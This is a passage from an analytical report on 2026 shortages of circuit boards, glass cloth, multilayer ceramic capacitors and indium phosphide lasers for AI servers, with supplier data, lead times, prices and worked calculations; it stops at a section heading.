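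Board factories can open fairly quickly. Nikkei Asia's *Thailand carves out a less-glamorous AI niche* reports that Victory Giant, Nvidia's leading board supplier, was preparing its second Thai plant less than a year after acquiring its first. But a new board factory needs glass cloth, foil and laminate, so it does little to relieve a shortage of those materials. Building one can also be difficult. In August 2026, Wang's *AI infrastructure orders extend PCB expansion race* reported that land, plant space and machinery were becoming scarce. Chien said more than 80% of equipment was taking longer than usual to arrive, and over a fifth was taking more than twice as long. A machine with a 30-month lead time ordered in October 2026 would arrive in April 2029.

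Profits have grown much less than in memory. Nittobo expects its electronic-materials business to make an operating profit of ¥28.0 billion on sales of ¥77.8 billion in the year to March 2027. That 36% margin is up from about 32% the year before but is less than half of SK hynix's. Nittobo raised its glass-cloth prices by 20% in August 2025, but a year later it planned no further increase for T-glass. Like TSMC, it appears to charge less than customers would pay, so its margin understates the shortage. The group's net profit is even more misleading, because Nittobo expects it to fall by 52%.

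Unimicron's factories were running at over 90% of capacity early in 2026. The company expected its prices to rise by about 5% a quarter in the first half of the year and 7% a quarter in the second, or 26% over the year. Ordinary DRAM prices roughly quadrupled in a similar period. Li's *AI PCB supply crunch squeezes margins on rising materials and energy costs* reported in April that board makers were also paying more for their own supplies, which reduced their margins. A board maker can therefore have low margins even during a severe shortage of boards.

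### HP, Dell and Canon

HP and Dell are among the PC makers struggling to get enough boards for 2027, according to the Nikkei article. An unnamed executive at an American PC maker told Nikkei that boards were hard to get even though PC shipments could fall again. In the third quarter of 2026, HP's shipments fell by 30.9% and Dell's by 25%. Board shortages do not explain all of that fall, and may not explain most of it, because memory was expensive and distributors were still selling PCs they had bought early in the year. But if a company wants fewer boards and still cannot get them, suppliers are probably giving priority to better customers.

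In November 张 reported that Canon had doubled its estimate of lost medical-equipment sales in 2026, from about ¥45 billion to ¥90 billion. TechRadar attributes the doubling to the board shortage, but Canon gave three reasons for its delays: a troubled update to its production system, a fire at a supplier's factory, and limited supplies of circuit boards and electronic components. Canon said it had largely dealt with the first problem and that parts were now the main obstacle, so the board shortage probably caused some of the increase but not the whole ¥90 billion.

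The loss is also less than 2% of Canon's expected annual revenue of ¥4.77 trillion. Canon thinks it can obtain enough parts for its current production plans by the second quarter of 2027, which again suggests that few customers face a 30-month wait.

### How far the shortages delay AI servers

Dell's results suggest that AI servers have been among the first products to receive scarce components. Its AI server revenue rose by 757% to $16.1 billion in the quarter to 1 May 2026, according to Deloitte, and it raised its forecast for the financial year to $60 billion. Board makers were already reporting long waits by then. Growth this large rules out a general halt, but Dell might have sold more with better supplies. Its forecast implies an average of only $14.6 billion in each of the remaining three quarters, which could reflect shortages of any component or ordinary caution.

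Large AI buyers have also secured supplies before others could. A board-industry executive told Nikkei that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026. In September, Amazon bought a stake worth about $48 million in Gold Circuit Electronics, a Taiwanese board maker. Some manufacturers have told customers that they will stop making standard boards.

Serving AI buyers first protects AI construction better when other industries use a larger share of each material. Chien expects supplies of low-expansion glass cloth, laminate and ABF to fall about 20% short of demand in 2027. If suppliers serve AI buyers first and those buyers account for 30% of demand, AI buyers get everything they want and other customers go short by 29%. If AI buyers account for 60% of demand, other customers go short by half. At 90%, AI buyers go short by 11% even if other customers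 get nothing.

The research firm Yole estimates that AI-grade products make up around 30% of the circuit-board market, so AI buyers can get more ordinary materials and factory space by outbidding other customers. There is less substrate capacity to take from others, since the substrate maker Unimicron expected AI to provide more than 60% of its sales in 2026. The best laminates have even fewer uses outside AI, and Chinese companies have had trouble getting theirs qualified and producing them reliably in volume.

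Substrates and T-glass are therefore more likely than ordinary boards to delay accelerators. In May, DIGITIMES's *AI chip boom strains ABF substrate supply chain* described ABF substrates as the next bottleneck after wafers and HBM. If a substrate shortage were already delaying production, unfinished packages should have accumulated at TSMC, but its inventory fell in the third quarter. The fall is only weak evidence against a shortage, because the inventory figure covers all of TSMC's products and a small number of unfinished AI packages would barely change it.

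The risk will be greater in 2027, when Nvidia ships more Rubin GPUs, which have larger substrates. TrendForce expects no new T-glass capacity from Nittobo before the middle of that year, and the chairman of Taiwan Glass expects the shortage to last until the end of 2027. For glass cloth in general, the board suppliers Starteam Global and Würth Elektronik said in a September analysis that they expected no significant easing before 2028.

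## Capacitors and other passive components in 2026

A server manufacturer must solder thousands of small parts to a circuit board before the board can work. Most of these are passive components, which store, limit or filter electric current but cannot switch it as a transistor does. Multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs) are the most numerous, and in 2026 the grades that accelerators need became hard to buy.

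### What an MLCC does

An accelerator that uses 2,000 watts at 0.8 volts draws 2,500 amperes. When many of its transistors start work at once, the current can jump by hundreds of amperes within nanoseconds. The regulator that supplies the chip takes around a microsecond to respond, which is far too slow, and the chip could make errors if its voltage dropped in the meantime. Capacitors beside and beneath the chip cover the gap by releasing stored charge. The amount of capacitance the chip needs is

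capacitance = extra current × response time ÷ permitted fall in voltage.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the current rises by 500 amperes, the regulator takes one microsecond to catch up and the chip tolerates a drop of 0.05 volts. The capacitors must then provide 10,000 microfarads, or 213 parts of 47 microfarads each. A real board needs more, because MLCCs lose capacitance under voltage and heat. They also have to be tiny to fit close to the chip, since even a few centimetres of wiring delays the current too much.

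### Why high-capacitance parts are hard to make

An MLCC is a stack of ceramic layers with a metal electrode on each side of every layer. Its capacitance is

C = n × ε × A ÷ d,

where n is the number of ceramic layers, A the area over which neighbouring electrodes overlap, d the thickness of each layer and ε a property of the ceramic. Thinner layers help twice. Take a capacitor with 300 ceramic layers, each one micrometre thick, and electrodes of the same thickness. If the manufacturer halves both thicknesses, 600 layers fit in the same height and each has twice the capacitance, so the total is four times as large.

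To make these layers, manufacturers spread ceramic powder and a binder into a thin film and print nickel electrodes on it. They then stack and press hundreds of sheets, cut them into pieces and fire them at over 1,000°C. A hole half a micrometre deep goes only partway through a one-micrometre layer, but it goes all the way through a half-micrometre layer and can short-circuit the part. The powder grains must also be much smaller than the layer's thickness. Nickel and ceramic shrink at different rates in the furnace, which can crack thin layers or pull them apart. Parts with more layers take longer to print and stack, so a factory that switches to high-capacitance MLCCs makes fewer pieces.

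Heat further limits which capacitors AI boards can use. The common consumer grade, X5R, works up to 85°C, so AI boards mostly use X6S, which works up to 105°C, and X7R, which works up to 125°C. TrendForce's *CSP In-House ASIC Boom Drives MLCC Specification Concentration* (2026) reported in June that manufacturers were still struggling with yields on the parts in highest demand, such as a 47-microfarad X6S capacitor one millimetre long and half a millimetre wide.

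### How many an AI server uses

AI servers are often said to use about ten times as many multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs) as ordinary servers. TrendForce's *MLCC Prices Are Expected to Rebound Due to Rising Demand* (2026) gives counts for two generations of Nvidia boards. HNST gives a range for an ordinary server, but it is a weak source because it sells parts. Nystedt (2025) repeats much higher press figures for AI servers.

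| Product | MLCCs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | Over 1,000 | TrendForce |
| Ordinary server | 2,200–4,000 | HNST |
| Cryptocurrency-mining rig | 3,000–4,000 | Nystedt |
| Nvidia GB200 board (Blackwell) | About 6,500 | TrendForce |
| Nvidia Rubin board | About 12,000 | TrendForce |
| AI server motherboard | Up to 30,000 | Nystedt |

An ordinary server is a complete machine, so the fairest comparison is with one of the 18 computing trays in an Nvidia rack, each of which holds two boards. A GB200 tray has about 13,000 MLCCs, three to six times as many as an ordinary server. A Rubin tray has about 24,000, or six to eleven times as many. The claim that AI servers use ten times as many is therefore too high for the GB200 and near the top of the range for Rubin. It may have started as a comparison with something else, since in the press figures AI boards also have ten times as many MLCCs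 as a mining rig and ten to twenty times as many as a phone.

The 36 boards in a Rubin rack need about 432,000 MLCCs, and the rack's network switches and power supplies need more. In June 2026 Murata shipped 140 billion MLCCs, Samsung Electro-Mechanics 98 billion and Taiyo Yuden 40 billion, according to TrendForce's *AI Demand Pushes Japanese and Korean MLCC Suppliers to Record Monthly Shipments* (2026). The boards for six million Rubin GPUs would use 36 billion, or about four days of the three companies' shipments. AI companies therefore use too few capacitors to have caused a general shortage by using them up. The shortage began with a few types that are difficult to make, and spread to others because manufacturers moved production towards the difficult types.

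Demand for one type of capacitor can also change suddenly. While AMD was testing its MI450 platform, it replaced all the tantalum and aluminium capacitors with MLCCs. TrendForce says this raised the number of 47-microfarad X6S parts per board from 1,440 to 10,544, so the same supply would be enough for only about one-seventh as many boards. A capacitor maker that had planned its production around the earlier design would have had far too little capacity.

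### Few makers and slow expansion

Murata of Japan is the largest manufacturer of multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs) and estimates its own market share at 40%. Its main rivals in high-end parts are Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea and Taiyo Yuden of Japan. Kyocera also makes MLCCs. TDK, another large Japanese manufacturer, concentrates on capacitors for cars. Even these companies have only recently started making some of the parts AI boards need. Murata began mass production of its most advanced types at the end of 2025, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics followed in March 2026.

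A newcomer cannot catch up by buying a complete production line, because the leading companies develop their own ceramic powders and much of their own machinery, and the know-how lies in how these work together. This also slows the leading companies' own expansion, since they have to enlarge several stages of production. Murata planned to start building a ¥9 billion line for ceramic materials in October 2026 and to open it in April 2028, according to 东方财富网's *全球MLCC龙头 计划扩产原材料* (2026). One of its production buildings in the Philippines took 26 months to build, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Murata Manufacturing opens new production building in Philippines to meet growing demand*.

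Customers then have to approve the parts. A standard endurance test alone, which runs capacitors hot and under voltage, takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A server company that changes supplier may also have to check that the whole board still holds its voltage steady.

The dates for new capacity slipped during 2026. In June TrendForce expected Murata's new plant at Izumo in Japan to reach full production in 2027. By August manufacturers had postponed capacity due in the last quarter of 2026 until 2027. At the end of November, according to 东方财富网's *AI带动MLCC市场淡季不淡* (2026), TrendForce expected Japan and South Korea to add almost no capacity in 2027, and most of their new capacity to arrive in 2028 or later. It still forecast that the shortage of AI-grade parts would last only until the middle of 2027. New factories would arrive too late to close the gap by then, but manufacturers could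 do so by improving yields or converting more consumer lines.

Murata announced a much larger expansion on 30 October. Evertiq's *Murata to invest €5.7 billion to double MLCC sales* (2026) reports that the company will spend about ¥1 trillion over five years and expects its MLCC sales in fiscal 2030 to be at least double those of fiscal 2025. Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15% a year. In the spring, according to AllMind, Murata had raised its forecast for growth in AI-server demand from 30% a year to 80%. If AI servers started at a tenth of total demand (a hypothetical share) and grew at 80% a year for five years while other demand stayed flat, total demand would almost triple. Murata may expect AI demand to slow well before then, or it may prefer risking a shortage to risking a glut.

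### Lead times and orders

By August, lead times for standard and high-end MLCCs had diverged. TrendForce's *MLCC Lead Times Diverge as High-End Products Stretch to 5–10 Months* (2026), drawing on Korean press reports, puts them at a fairly stable 14 to 18 weeks for standard MLCCs and 15 to 20 weeks for high-capacitance and high-voltage ones. Some high-capacitance parts from Samsung Electro-Mechanics took about 40 weeks. Wang (2026) described the same division in *AI server demand pushes high-end MLCC lead times toward 40 weeks*.

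The 40-week figure comes from DigiKey, a distributor that sells many parts in small quantities, so it may be a poor guide to the wait for a large customer with a contract. Other evidence suggests 20 weeks was more typical. In mid-August, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Murata and Yageo had no stock of certain server MLCCs but expected more between November and January, roughly 11 to 24 weeks later. Envalith's figures also allow a rough check on Murata. Murata's capacitor backlog grew by 89.5% in the year to March 2026, to ¥269 billion. Subtracting that increase from the ¥1,064 billion of orders it received leaves sales of about ¥936 billion, so the backlog equalled about 15 weeks of sales.

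Order figures exaggerate the shortage. *MLCC Manufacturers Consider Price Increase as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* (passive-components.eu) cites a February report that orders for AI-server MLCCs were double the available capacity. TrendForce's *AI Demand for High-End MLCCs* (2026) gives late-June book-to-bill ratios, which compare new orders with sales, of 1.30 for Murata, 1.31 for Samsung Electro-Mechanics and 1.25 for Taiyo Yuden. But the wait for some X6S parts had grown from eight weeks to as many as 20, and customers order further ahead when waits lengthen. If the increase took six months, customers with steady needs would have placed 12 extra weeks of orders in 26 weeks. They would have ordered 46% more than they used, which is more than enough to produce a ratio of 1.3.

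The ratios are also hard to reconcile with TrendForce's figure of 1.04 for the whole industry. If Murata has 40% of the market and shipments roughly indicate the other two companies' shares, the three together have almost 80%. The other manufacturers would then need a ratio below 0.1, even though Taiwanese factories were filling up. The three companies' ratios may cover only their high-end parts, or the industry figure may be a simple average of many small manufacturers.

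Shipments are better evidence of real demand. The June total for the three companies was the highest for any month in five years.

### Prices rise most for the wrong parts

MLCC prices usually fall each year as competition increases. In May 2026 TrendForce reported a drop of less than 0.5% in the latest negotiations, the smallest in nearly three years. The later price changes in the table are also from TrendForce. They appear in *SEMCO Leads 4Q26 OEM Price Hikes, Signaling Start of MLCC Industry Upcycle* (2026) and in an October forecast, which *TrendForce预测：AI CPU需求强劲，高容量MLCC缺货将延续至2027H1* (IT之家, 2026) summarises.

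| 2026 | Seller | Parts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Taiyo Yuden | Low-capacitance consumer and car parts | Up 6–13% |
| June | Chinese distributors | Consumer grade | Up 15–25% |
| July | Spot market | Consumer grade | Two to three times the original price |
| Fourth quarter | Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Consumer grade | Up 25–30% |
| Fourth quarter | Samsung Electro-Mechanics | AI-server grade | Up 10–20% |
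| Early October | Spot market | Low- and medium-capacitance consumer grade | Down 5% |

The largest MLCC price increases were for consumer parts, although phone and laptop sales were weak and AI parts were scarcer. Samsung Electro-Mechanics raised consumer prices partly to discourage orders and free its production lines for better parts. Distributors had also been stockpiling consumer MLCCs while actual orders from electronics manufacturers fell. An analyst who ranked MLCCs by price increase would therefore have misidentified which ones threatened AI data-centre construction.

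Consumer spot prices fell in October, but contract prices kept rising because the large manufacturers were leaving the consumer market faster than demand was falling. In the negotiations for early 2027, some Japanese manufacturers planned their first price increases for companies that assemble electronics for other brands. 第一财经's *头部厂商议价权重塑 MLCC缺货潮或延续至2027上半年 产业链机遇如何把握？* (2026) relays a market report that Samsung Electro-Mechanics had refused Apple a price cut, saying it made little sense to reserve capacity for Apple at the old price.

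### Contracts and orders for Taiwanese makers

Large customers responded by reserving supplies of multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs). In August, Wang (2026) reported the return of multi-year contracts in *AI server demand revives long-term MLCC supply agreements as shortages intensify*. By then, Samsung Electro-Mechanics had long-term agreements with about ten customers and had signed two agreements for AI-server MLCCs covering all of 2027, together worth about 745 billion won (roughly $560 million). According to TrendForce's *MLCC Market Bulletin* (2026), chip-packaging companies were also seeking contracts because they use small MLCCs inside the package.

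Orders that the Japanese and South Korean companies turned away went to manufacturers in Taiwan and China. In June, Wang (2026, *AI sparks tight supply warning for high-end passive components*) reported that factories at Taiwan's Yageo and Walsin were running at high or full utilisation. In July, Wang (2026, *AI buildouts accelerate MLCC shortages; Taiwan firms eye 2H26 spillover orders*) expected Taiwanese companies to gain AI-server orders in the second half of the year. TrendForce says most of the extra orders were for consumer MLCCs and that these manufacturers still had yield problems.

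The extra orders can help AI construction even if no Taiwanese capacitors go into accelerator boards, because they let Murata and Samsung Electro-Mechanics convert more consumer lines to AI production. Evertiq's *AI demand squeezes consumer MLCCs* (2026) reports that Dell, HP, ASUS and Acer were testing Chinese MLCCs in September. By late November, the long-term agreements also included suppliers outside Japan and South Korea.

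### Makers' profits

Murata's sales rose 20.8% to ¥1.091 trillion in the six months to September, and its operating profit rose 48.9% to ¥245.9 billion, according to SmartArena's *Murata v prvom polroku fiškálneho 2026 zvýšila tržby o 20,8 %* (2026). Subtracting the April–June results in Quartr's *Murata Manufacturing (6981) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) gives an operating margin of 25% for July to September, up from just under 20% in the previous quarter. Murata raised its full-year operating profit forecast from ¥430 billion to ¥520 billion, according to 日本時事新聞's *村田製作所、通期営業益予想を5200億円に上方修正 データセンター向け部品が伸びる* (2026).

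SK hynix's margin was more than three times as high in the same quarter. TrendForce reported in late August that Murata was keeping its prices unchanged, so its profits probably grew because it sold more capacitors and a larger share of them were expensive models. A weaker yen also helped. Kyocera's half-year operating profit rose by 56.4%, but 日本時事新聞's *京セラ、通期売上高予想を2兆1200億円に上方修正 中間期はAI向け部品で増益* (2026) attributes the growth to chip packages as well as capacitors.

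### Other passive components

Resistors limit current, inductors smooth it by storing energy in a magnetic field, and ferrite beads block electrical noise. TrendForce reported price rises of 15–20% for resistors and ferrite beads around the start of 2026, but attributed these to the cost of silver and copper, not a lack of parts. Murata's sales of inductors and noise filters grew by 11% in the year to March 2026, and Murata (2026) announced a ¥6.2 billion building for noise filters in Thailand. Neither is evidence of a shortage, since a company may expand because it expects to sell more.

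Polymer capacitors, which use a conductive plastic and are usually larger than MLCCs, were a greater worry. TrendForce's *MLCC Market Bulletin* (2025) reported price rises and concern about how few companies make them. It also forecast that Nvidia would replace polymer capacitors with MLCCs and aluminium capacitors in its 2026 products. Borecraft's *Panasonic hikes SP-Cap prices as AI servers tighten passive supply* describes a later price increase. AMD also moved demand towards MLCCs when it dropped tantalum and aluminium capacitors. When a company replaces a scarce part, it can therefore worsen the shortage of the substitute.

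### Whether a part costing cents can hold up a rack

A board may not work reliably without its full set of capacitors, so a shortage can delay a rack. Buyers could easily afford to pay more for them. At an illustrative average price of five cents each, the MLCCs in a Rubin rack cost about $22,000. Paying ten times as much would add less than 7% to the cost of the rack, if the rack costs $3 million (also an illustrative figure). Murata's president, Norio Nakajima, has said that AI-server customers care less about price than about reliable supply, according to SemiMedia.

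Paying more does not help buyers much within a few months. It cannot raise the yield of a half-micrometre layer or shorten an endurance test, and the rival bidders for X6S parts are mostly other AI companies that can also pay ten times as much. Manufacturers also tend to supply customers with contracts first. TrendForce warned in June that cloud companies with long-term agreements would receive priority, while server makers without them could face higher prices and late deliveries.

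Contract manufacturers have usually bought the capacitors for cloud companies' servers. They have little reason to pay ten times the normal price for parts, because the cloud company bears most of the cost when a rack is late. By November, some cloud companies had begun ordering multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs) directly from the companies that make them.

There is little sign that capacitor shortages had halted AI-server production by the end of November. TrendForce's reports from May to November describe long waits, empty stocks and higher prices, but no stopped production lines. Large cloud companies with contracts were probably getting most of what they needed, while smaller server makers faced a greater risk of delay. By the end of November, the shortage had also spread beyond GPU boards to the power circuits around CPUs, to network switches and to the optical modules that connect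 racks.

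## Lasers and other optical parts, 2025 to 2026

The lasers that carry data between racks were scarce in 2026. A thousand Rubin GPUs fill 14 of Nvidia's racks, and the largest clusters spread over whole buildings. Many of the links between racks use light because they are too long for copper, which loses more of a signal's energy as its frequency rises.

### Inside a transceiver

An optical transceiver is a module, about as long as a finger, that plugs into a switch or server at each end of a fibre. When a switch sends data, a digital signal processor (DSP) in the module first cleans up the electrical signal, which has weakened on its way across the circuit board. A modulator then uses the signal to vary the brightness of a laser beam billions of times a second, and the light enters the fibre. At the other end, a detector turns the light back into an electric current, and another DSP corrects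 the distortion. The fastest modules that manufacturers shipped in large numbers in 2026 carried 1.6 terabits per second, typically in eight lanes of 200 gigabits each.

There are two main ways to produce the light. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) combines a laser and a modulator on one chip. The laser shines steadily, and the modulator absorbs more or less of the light as its voltage changes. Each lane needs its own EML. A continuous-wave (CW) laser has no modulator and feeds a separate silicon chip, which splits the beam into several lanes and modulates each one. This approach, called silicon photonics, needs fewer and simpler lasers. The American laser maker Lumentum told analysts in early 2026 that it expected silicon photonics to dominate 1.6-terabit modules, but that its EML shipments would still grow considerably (StatementDog, *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*).

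A shortage of DSPs can also delay transceivers. Rubin gives each GPU 1.6 terabits per second of network capacity, and Chiam and colleagues say this started the use of 3-nanometre DSPs, which compete with accelerators for N3 wafers. A DSP is much smaller than a GPU, so a few extra wafers would yield many more DSPs.

### Lasers for 1,000 accelerators

Rubin's 1.6 terabits per GPU also allows a rough count of the lasers a cluster needs. The other assumptions are illustrative. Each of 1,000 GPUs has one 1.6-terabit link to a first layer of switches, which has just as many links to a second layer, so all the GPUs can communicate at full speed at once. The network then has 2,000 links, all of them optical, and 4,000 transceivers with 32,000 lanes in total.

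The cluster needs 32,000 lasers if it uses EMLs, or 8,000 if it uses silicon photonics and each CW laser feeds four lanes. A larger cluster would need a third layer of switches and therefore another 2,000 transceivers for every 1,000 GPUs, so demand for lasers can grow faster than the number of accelerators.

Networks are more flexible than accelerator packages, which cannot work with a missing memory stack. A buyer short of transceivers could halve the number of links between the two layers of switches. That would save 1,000 transceivers, but the GPUs would sometimes have to wait for data. The buyer could instead use optical circuit switches in the second layer. These redirect light without converting it to electrical signals, so the 1,000 transceivers at that end of the links would not be needed. A shortage of lasers may therefore slow clusters or change their design before it leaves accelerators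 in storage.

### Why laser production is slow to expand

Silicon emits light very poorly, so manufacturers make both EMLs and CW lasers from indium phosphide, a brittle crystal. Two American companies, Lumentum and Coherent, have most of the world's indium phosphide capacity, according to *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026). Nvidia has invested $2 billion in each. Transceiver makers without their own laser factories, such as China's Innolight, have to buy lasers from these two companies or their smaller rivals.

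Production begins with a substrate, a thin disc sliced from an indium phosphide crystal. The laser maker grows many layers of slightly different composition on it, then etches the lasers, splits the wafer into bars, coats the ends and tests the individual chips. A small error in a layer's thickness can give the light the wrong wavelength, and a flaw in the crystal can make a laser wear out early.

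The wafers are also small. Many factories use three-inch wafers, which have one-sixteenth of the area of the 12-inch wafers TSMC uses for processors. In late 2025 Lumentum was moving to four-inch wafers, according to StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. These have 78% more area than three-inch wafers. Coherent went straight to six-inch wafers at its factory in Sherman, Texas. In AllMind's *COHR Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, the company said a six-inch wafer produces more than four times as many chips as a three-inch one, at less than half the cost.

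Changing wafer size can lower yields while engineers adjust the process, but Coherent seems to have avoided this. Futurum Group's *Coherent Q4 FY 2026 Earnings* reports that by August 2026, Coherent's six-inch lines in Texas and Sweden had higher yields than its older three-inch lines. A third six-inch line, in Zurich, should open in the first half of 2027.

Few companies make indium phosphide substrates. The main ones are California-based AXT and two Japanese companies, Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals. AXT produces its substrates in China, which has required export licences for indium phosphide since February 2025. In July 2026 Lumentum signed an agreement with AXT that reserves capacity until the end of 2031, with an initial deposit of $43.5 million and a second of the same size to follow. The deposits can pay for more furnaces, but AXT's exports from China will still depend on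 licences.

Substrates did not seem to be the main limit in August 2026. Coherent said it had secured enough for its expansion through 2027. Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said he was "probably pretty comfortable" with substrate supply, thanks to AXT and a Japanese supplier, but that this might change in a quarter or two if demand kept accelerating (Semiconductor Today, *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*, 2026).

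Adding factory capacity takes longer than securing substrates. Lumentum bought a chip factory in Greensboro, North Carolina, in March 2026 and is converting it from gallium arsenide chips to indium phosphide ones. It expects the first revenue from the factory in early 2028 and full production no earlier than late 2028, because it has to install new machines, develop a stable process and show customers that the lasers will last for years. Until then, most of its growth has to come from two factories in Japan, where EMLs and CW lasers compete for the same machines.

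### How long buyers wait and how much they lack

An often-repeated claim is that lead times for optical networking parts rose from 12–16 weeks to 36–56 weeks. It appears in a Supply Chain Connect article from the distributor Fusion Worldwide and comes from Fusion's own report on the first quarter of 2026. The article gives 36–50 weeks for 800-gigabit transceivers and 40–56 weeks for network switches, so the 56-week figure is for switches, which are not optical parts. It is also unclear whether the earlier 12–16 weeks applied to transceivers, switches or both. Even 36–50 weeks is a serious delay, but Fusion relies partly on what distributors see, and the largest buyers usually deal directly with manufacturers.

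The article also says that some companies, which it does not name, had accelerators and memory but could not start using them because network equipment was late.

Laser makers' own estimates of the shortfall are more useful. In May 2026 Lumentum said its EML supply was about 30% below demand and the gap for pump lasers was even wider, according to Converge Digest. Pump lasers amplify light in long fibres, including those between data centres. Hurlston said in August that the link between two AI sites could double the backbone capacity one large cloud company had built worldwide in a decade, according to StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Pump lasers are typically made of gallium arsenide, so more indium phosphide would not solve this part of the shortage.

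If supply is 30% below demand, a 43% increase in supply closes the gap, provided demand stays the same. Lumentum planned to ship over 50% more EMLs in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but still expected to be well short of demand at the end of the year. Some of that growth came before May, so the comparison is rough, but demand was probably growing almost as quickly as output. Lumentum also reported a large shortage of CW lasers, so buyers could not avoid the EML shortage simply by switching to silicon photonics.

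These gaps measure what customers asked for, and the optical industry has particular reason to distrust such figures. Lumentum was once part of JDS Uniphase, which was hurt in the 2001 bust. This time customers have made firmer commitments. By early 2026 Lumentum had allocated all its EML capacity through the end of 2027 under long-term agreements. Its pump laser contracts typically last three years, and most are take-or-pay.

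In October 2026 Hurlston told Bloomberg that Lumentum was sold out through 2029 (Holloway, 2026, *Lumentum Shares Jump as CEO Says Orders Sold Out to 2029*). That period includes the first two years of production at Greensboro. Two months earlier, he had told analysts he expected news about contracts to fill the factory "over the next couple of quarters". Lumentum may have signed the contracts unusually quickly, or "sold out" may include agreements that customers were still negotiating, as it did at SK hynix.

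### Results and expansion plans

Lumentum's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.263 billion, 136.5% more than a year earlier, and the company forecast $1.575–1.625 billion for the fourth, according to SmartArena's *Lumentum v prvom fiškálnom štvrťroku viac než zdvojnásobil tržby* (2026). The margins in the table exclude items such as share-based pay. Lumentum's latest margins come from TMTPost's *Lumentum第一财季营收为12.60亿美元，略高于市场预期* and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026), and its 2025 margins from the company itself. Coherent's figures come from Webull's *Coherent (COHR.US) Q4 conference call* and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Coherent Sheds 12% After Q1 2027 Earnings Hit EDGAR* (2026).

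| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumentum | July–September 2025 | $0.53 billion | 39.4% | 18.7% |
| Lumentum | April–June 2026 | $1.01 billion | 50.4% | 36.6% |
| Lumentum | July–September 2026 | $1.26 billion | 53.2% | 42.3% |
| Coherent | April–June 2026 | About $2.05 billion | 40.2% | Not available |
| Coherent | July–September 2026 | $2.37 billion | Not available | Not available |

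Higher prices explain much less of this growth than they do in memory. Lumentum's margins imply that its production costs rose by about 83% over the year, compared with 10% at Micron. If the average product cost the same to make as a year earlier, Lumentum shipped 83% more units and received about 29% more revenue per unit. Some of that increase came from selling more expensive products, such as 1.6-terabit transceivers, but the company also raised some prices and charged a premium for capacity in Japan.

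Lumentum's inventory does not suggest overproduction. It grew by 47% in the year to June 2026, but sales grew faster, so the stock fell from about 20 weeks of production costs to 18. Net profit would have been a very poor guide, because a conversion of debt into shares produced a $7.8 billion non-cash charge. Under standard accounting rules, this gave Lumentum a $7.2 billion loss in what was otherwise its most profitable quarter up to that point.

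Coherent makes a wider range of products, including complete transceivers, and has a lower gross margin. It nevertheless named indium phosphide as the main limit on its growth in August 2026, when its order book for the year to June 2027 was almost full. Its production of indium phosphide lasers had risen by 80% in a year. 郑 reports that Coherent's data-centre revenue then grew by 79% in the year to the third quarter, which fits the company's claim that laser supply determined how fast it could grow.

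Coherent expected to double its indium phosphide capacity in the year to September 2026 and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027, which would bring it to over four times its autumn 2025 level. Laser makers can expand quickly by using larger wafers, an option memory makers and TSMC do not have, so the laser shortage could end sooner than theirs if demand growth slows.

Investors face the same risk. Ehsan (2026), in *Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter*, reports that Coherent expects annual growth of more than 60% and its first $4 billion quarter by its 2028 financial year, but questions whether the company's spending on capacity will pay off before the biggest orders arrive. New Chinese indium phosphide factories could add even more supply, although Lumentum said in August that it had seen no real effect from them.

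### Co-packaged optics

Signals between a switch chip and a plug-in transceiver must cross the circuit board, which wastes power and is one reason the transceiver needs a DSP. Co-packaged optics puts the modulators and detectors inside the switch chip's package, a few millimetres from the chip. The electrical signal then stays strong enough for designers to leave out the DSP, which also saves some N3 capacity. The lasers usually remain in a separate module at the front of the switch, because heat shortens their lives and technicians must be able to replace them.

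When Nvidia announced its co-packaged switches in March 2025, it said they needed only a quarter as many lasers. This is plausible compared with EMLs if each laser supplies four lanes instead of one, but silicon photonics already allows lanes to share a laser. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 GPUs and assumes four lanes per laser in both cases. Co-packaging replaces the 3,000 transceivers at the switches and leaves the 1,000 at the GPUs.

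| Design | EMLs | Ordinary CW lasers | High-power CW lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers with EMLs | 32,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Transceivers with silicon photonics | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Co-packaged switches, silicon photonics at the GPUs | 0 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Co-packaging uses the same number of lasers as silicon photonics, but most of them are high-power. Lumentum's high-power lasers produce up to 400 milliwatts. More powerful lasers are generally longer chips, so fewer fit on a wafer. If each high-power laser took three times as much indium phosphide as an ordinary CW laser (an invented ratio), the co-packaged network would need two and a half times as much as the silicon photonics network.

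High-power lasers were already the scarcest kind. Hurlston said in August 2026 that Lumentum was "very much further behind" on them than on other lasers, because demand was growing faster than the company could expand. But Lumentum expected only about $50 million in revenue from them in the last quarter of the year, or 3% of the total revenue it later forecast for that quarter. The laser shortage in 2026 therefore came mainly from demand for ordinary transceivers and long-distance links.

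Many customers plan to use near-packaged optics first, with the optical parts on the circuit board beside the accelerator. This is easier to manufacture than co-packaging but uses more power. Some designs use the same high-power lasers, while others build in medium-power ones. In November Lumentum announced that a second large customer had committed to buying more than $5 billion of parts for near-packaged or co-packaged optics, about what the company would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate.

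Demand could grow much further if optics replaces the copper that joins GPUs within a group. Nvidia says these connections carry 3.6 terabytes per second for each Rubin GPU, counting both directions. That is 14.4 terabits per second each way, nine times the capacity of the GPU's link to the wider network. Designers will probably keep copper inside the rack at first, since Lumentum expects the first optical versions to connect groups of GPUs that span several racks. Lumentum expects customers to start buying many more high-power lasers in the second half of 2027, before Greensboro's first chip sales, and to install the optical connections in 2028.

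## Whether chip design held up construction, 2024 to 2026

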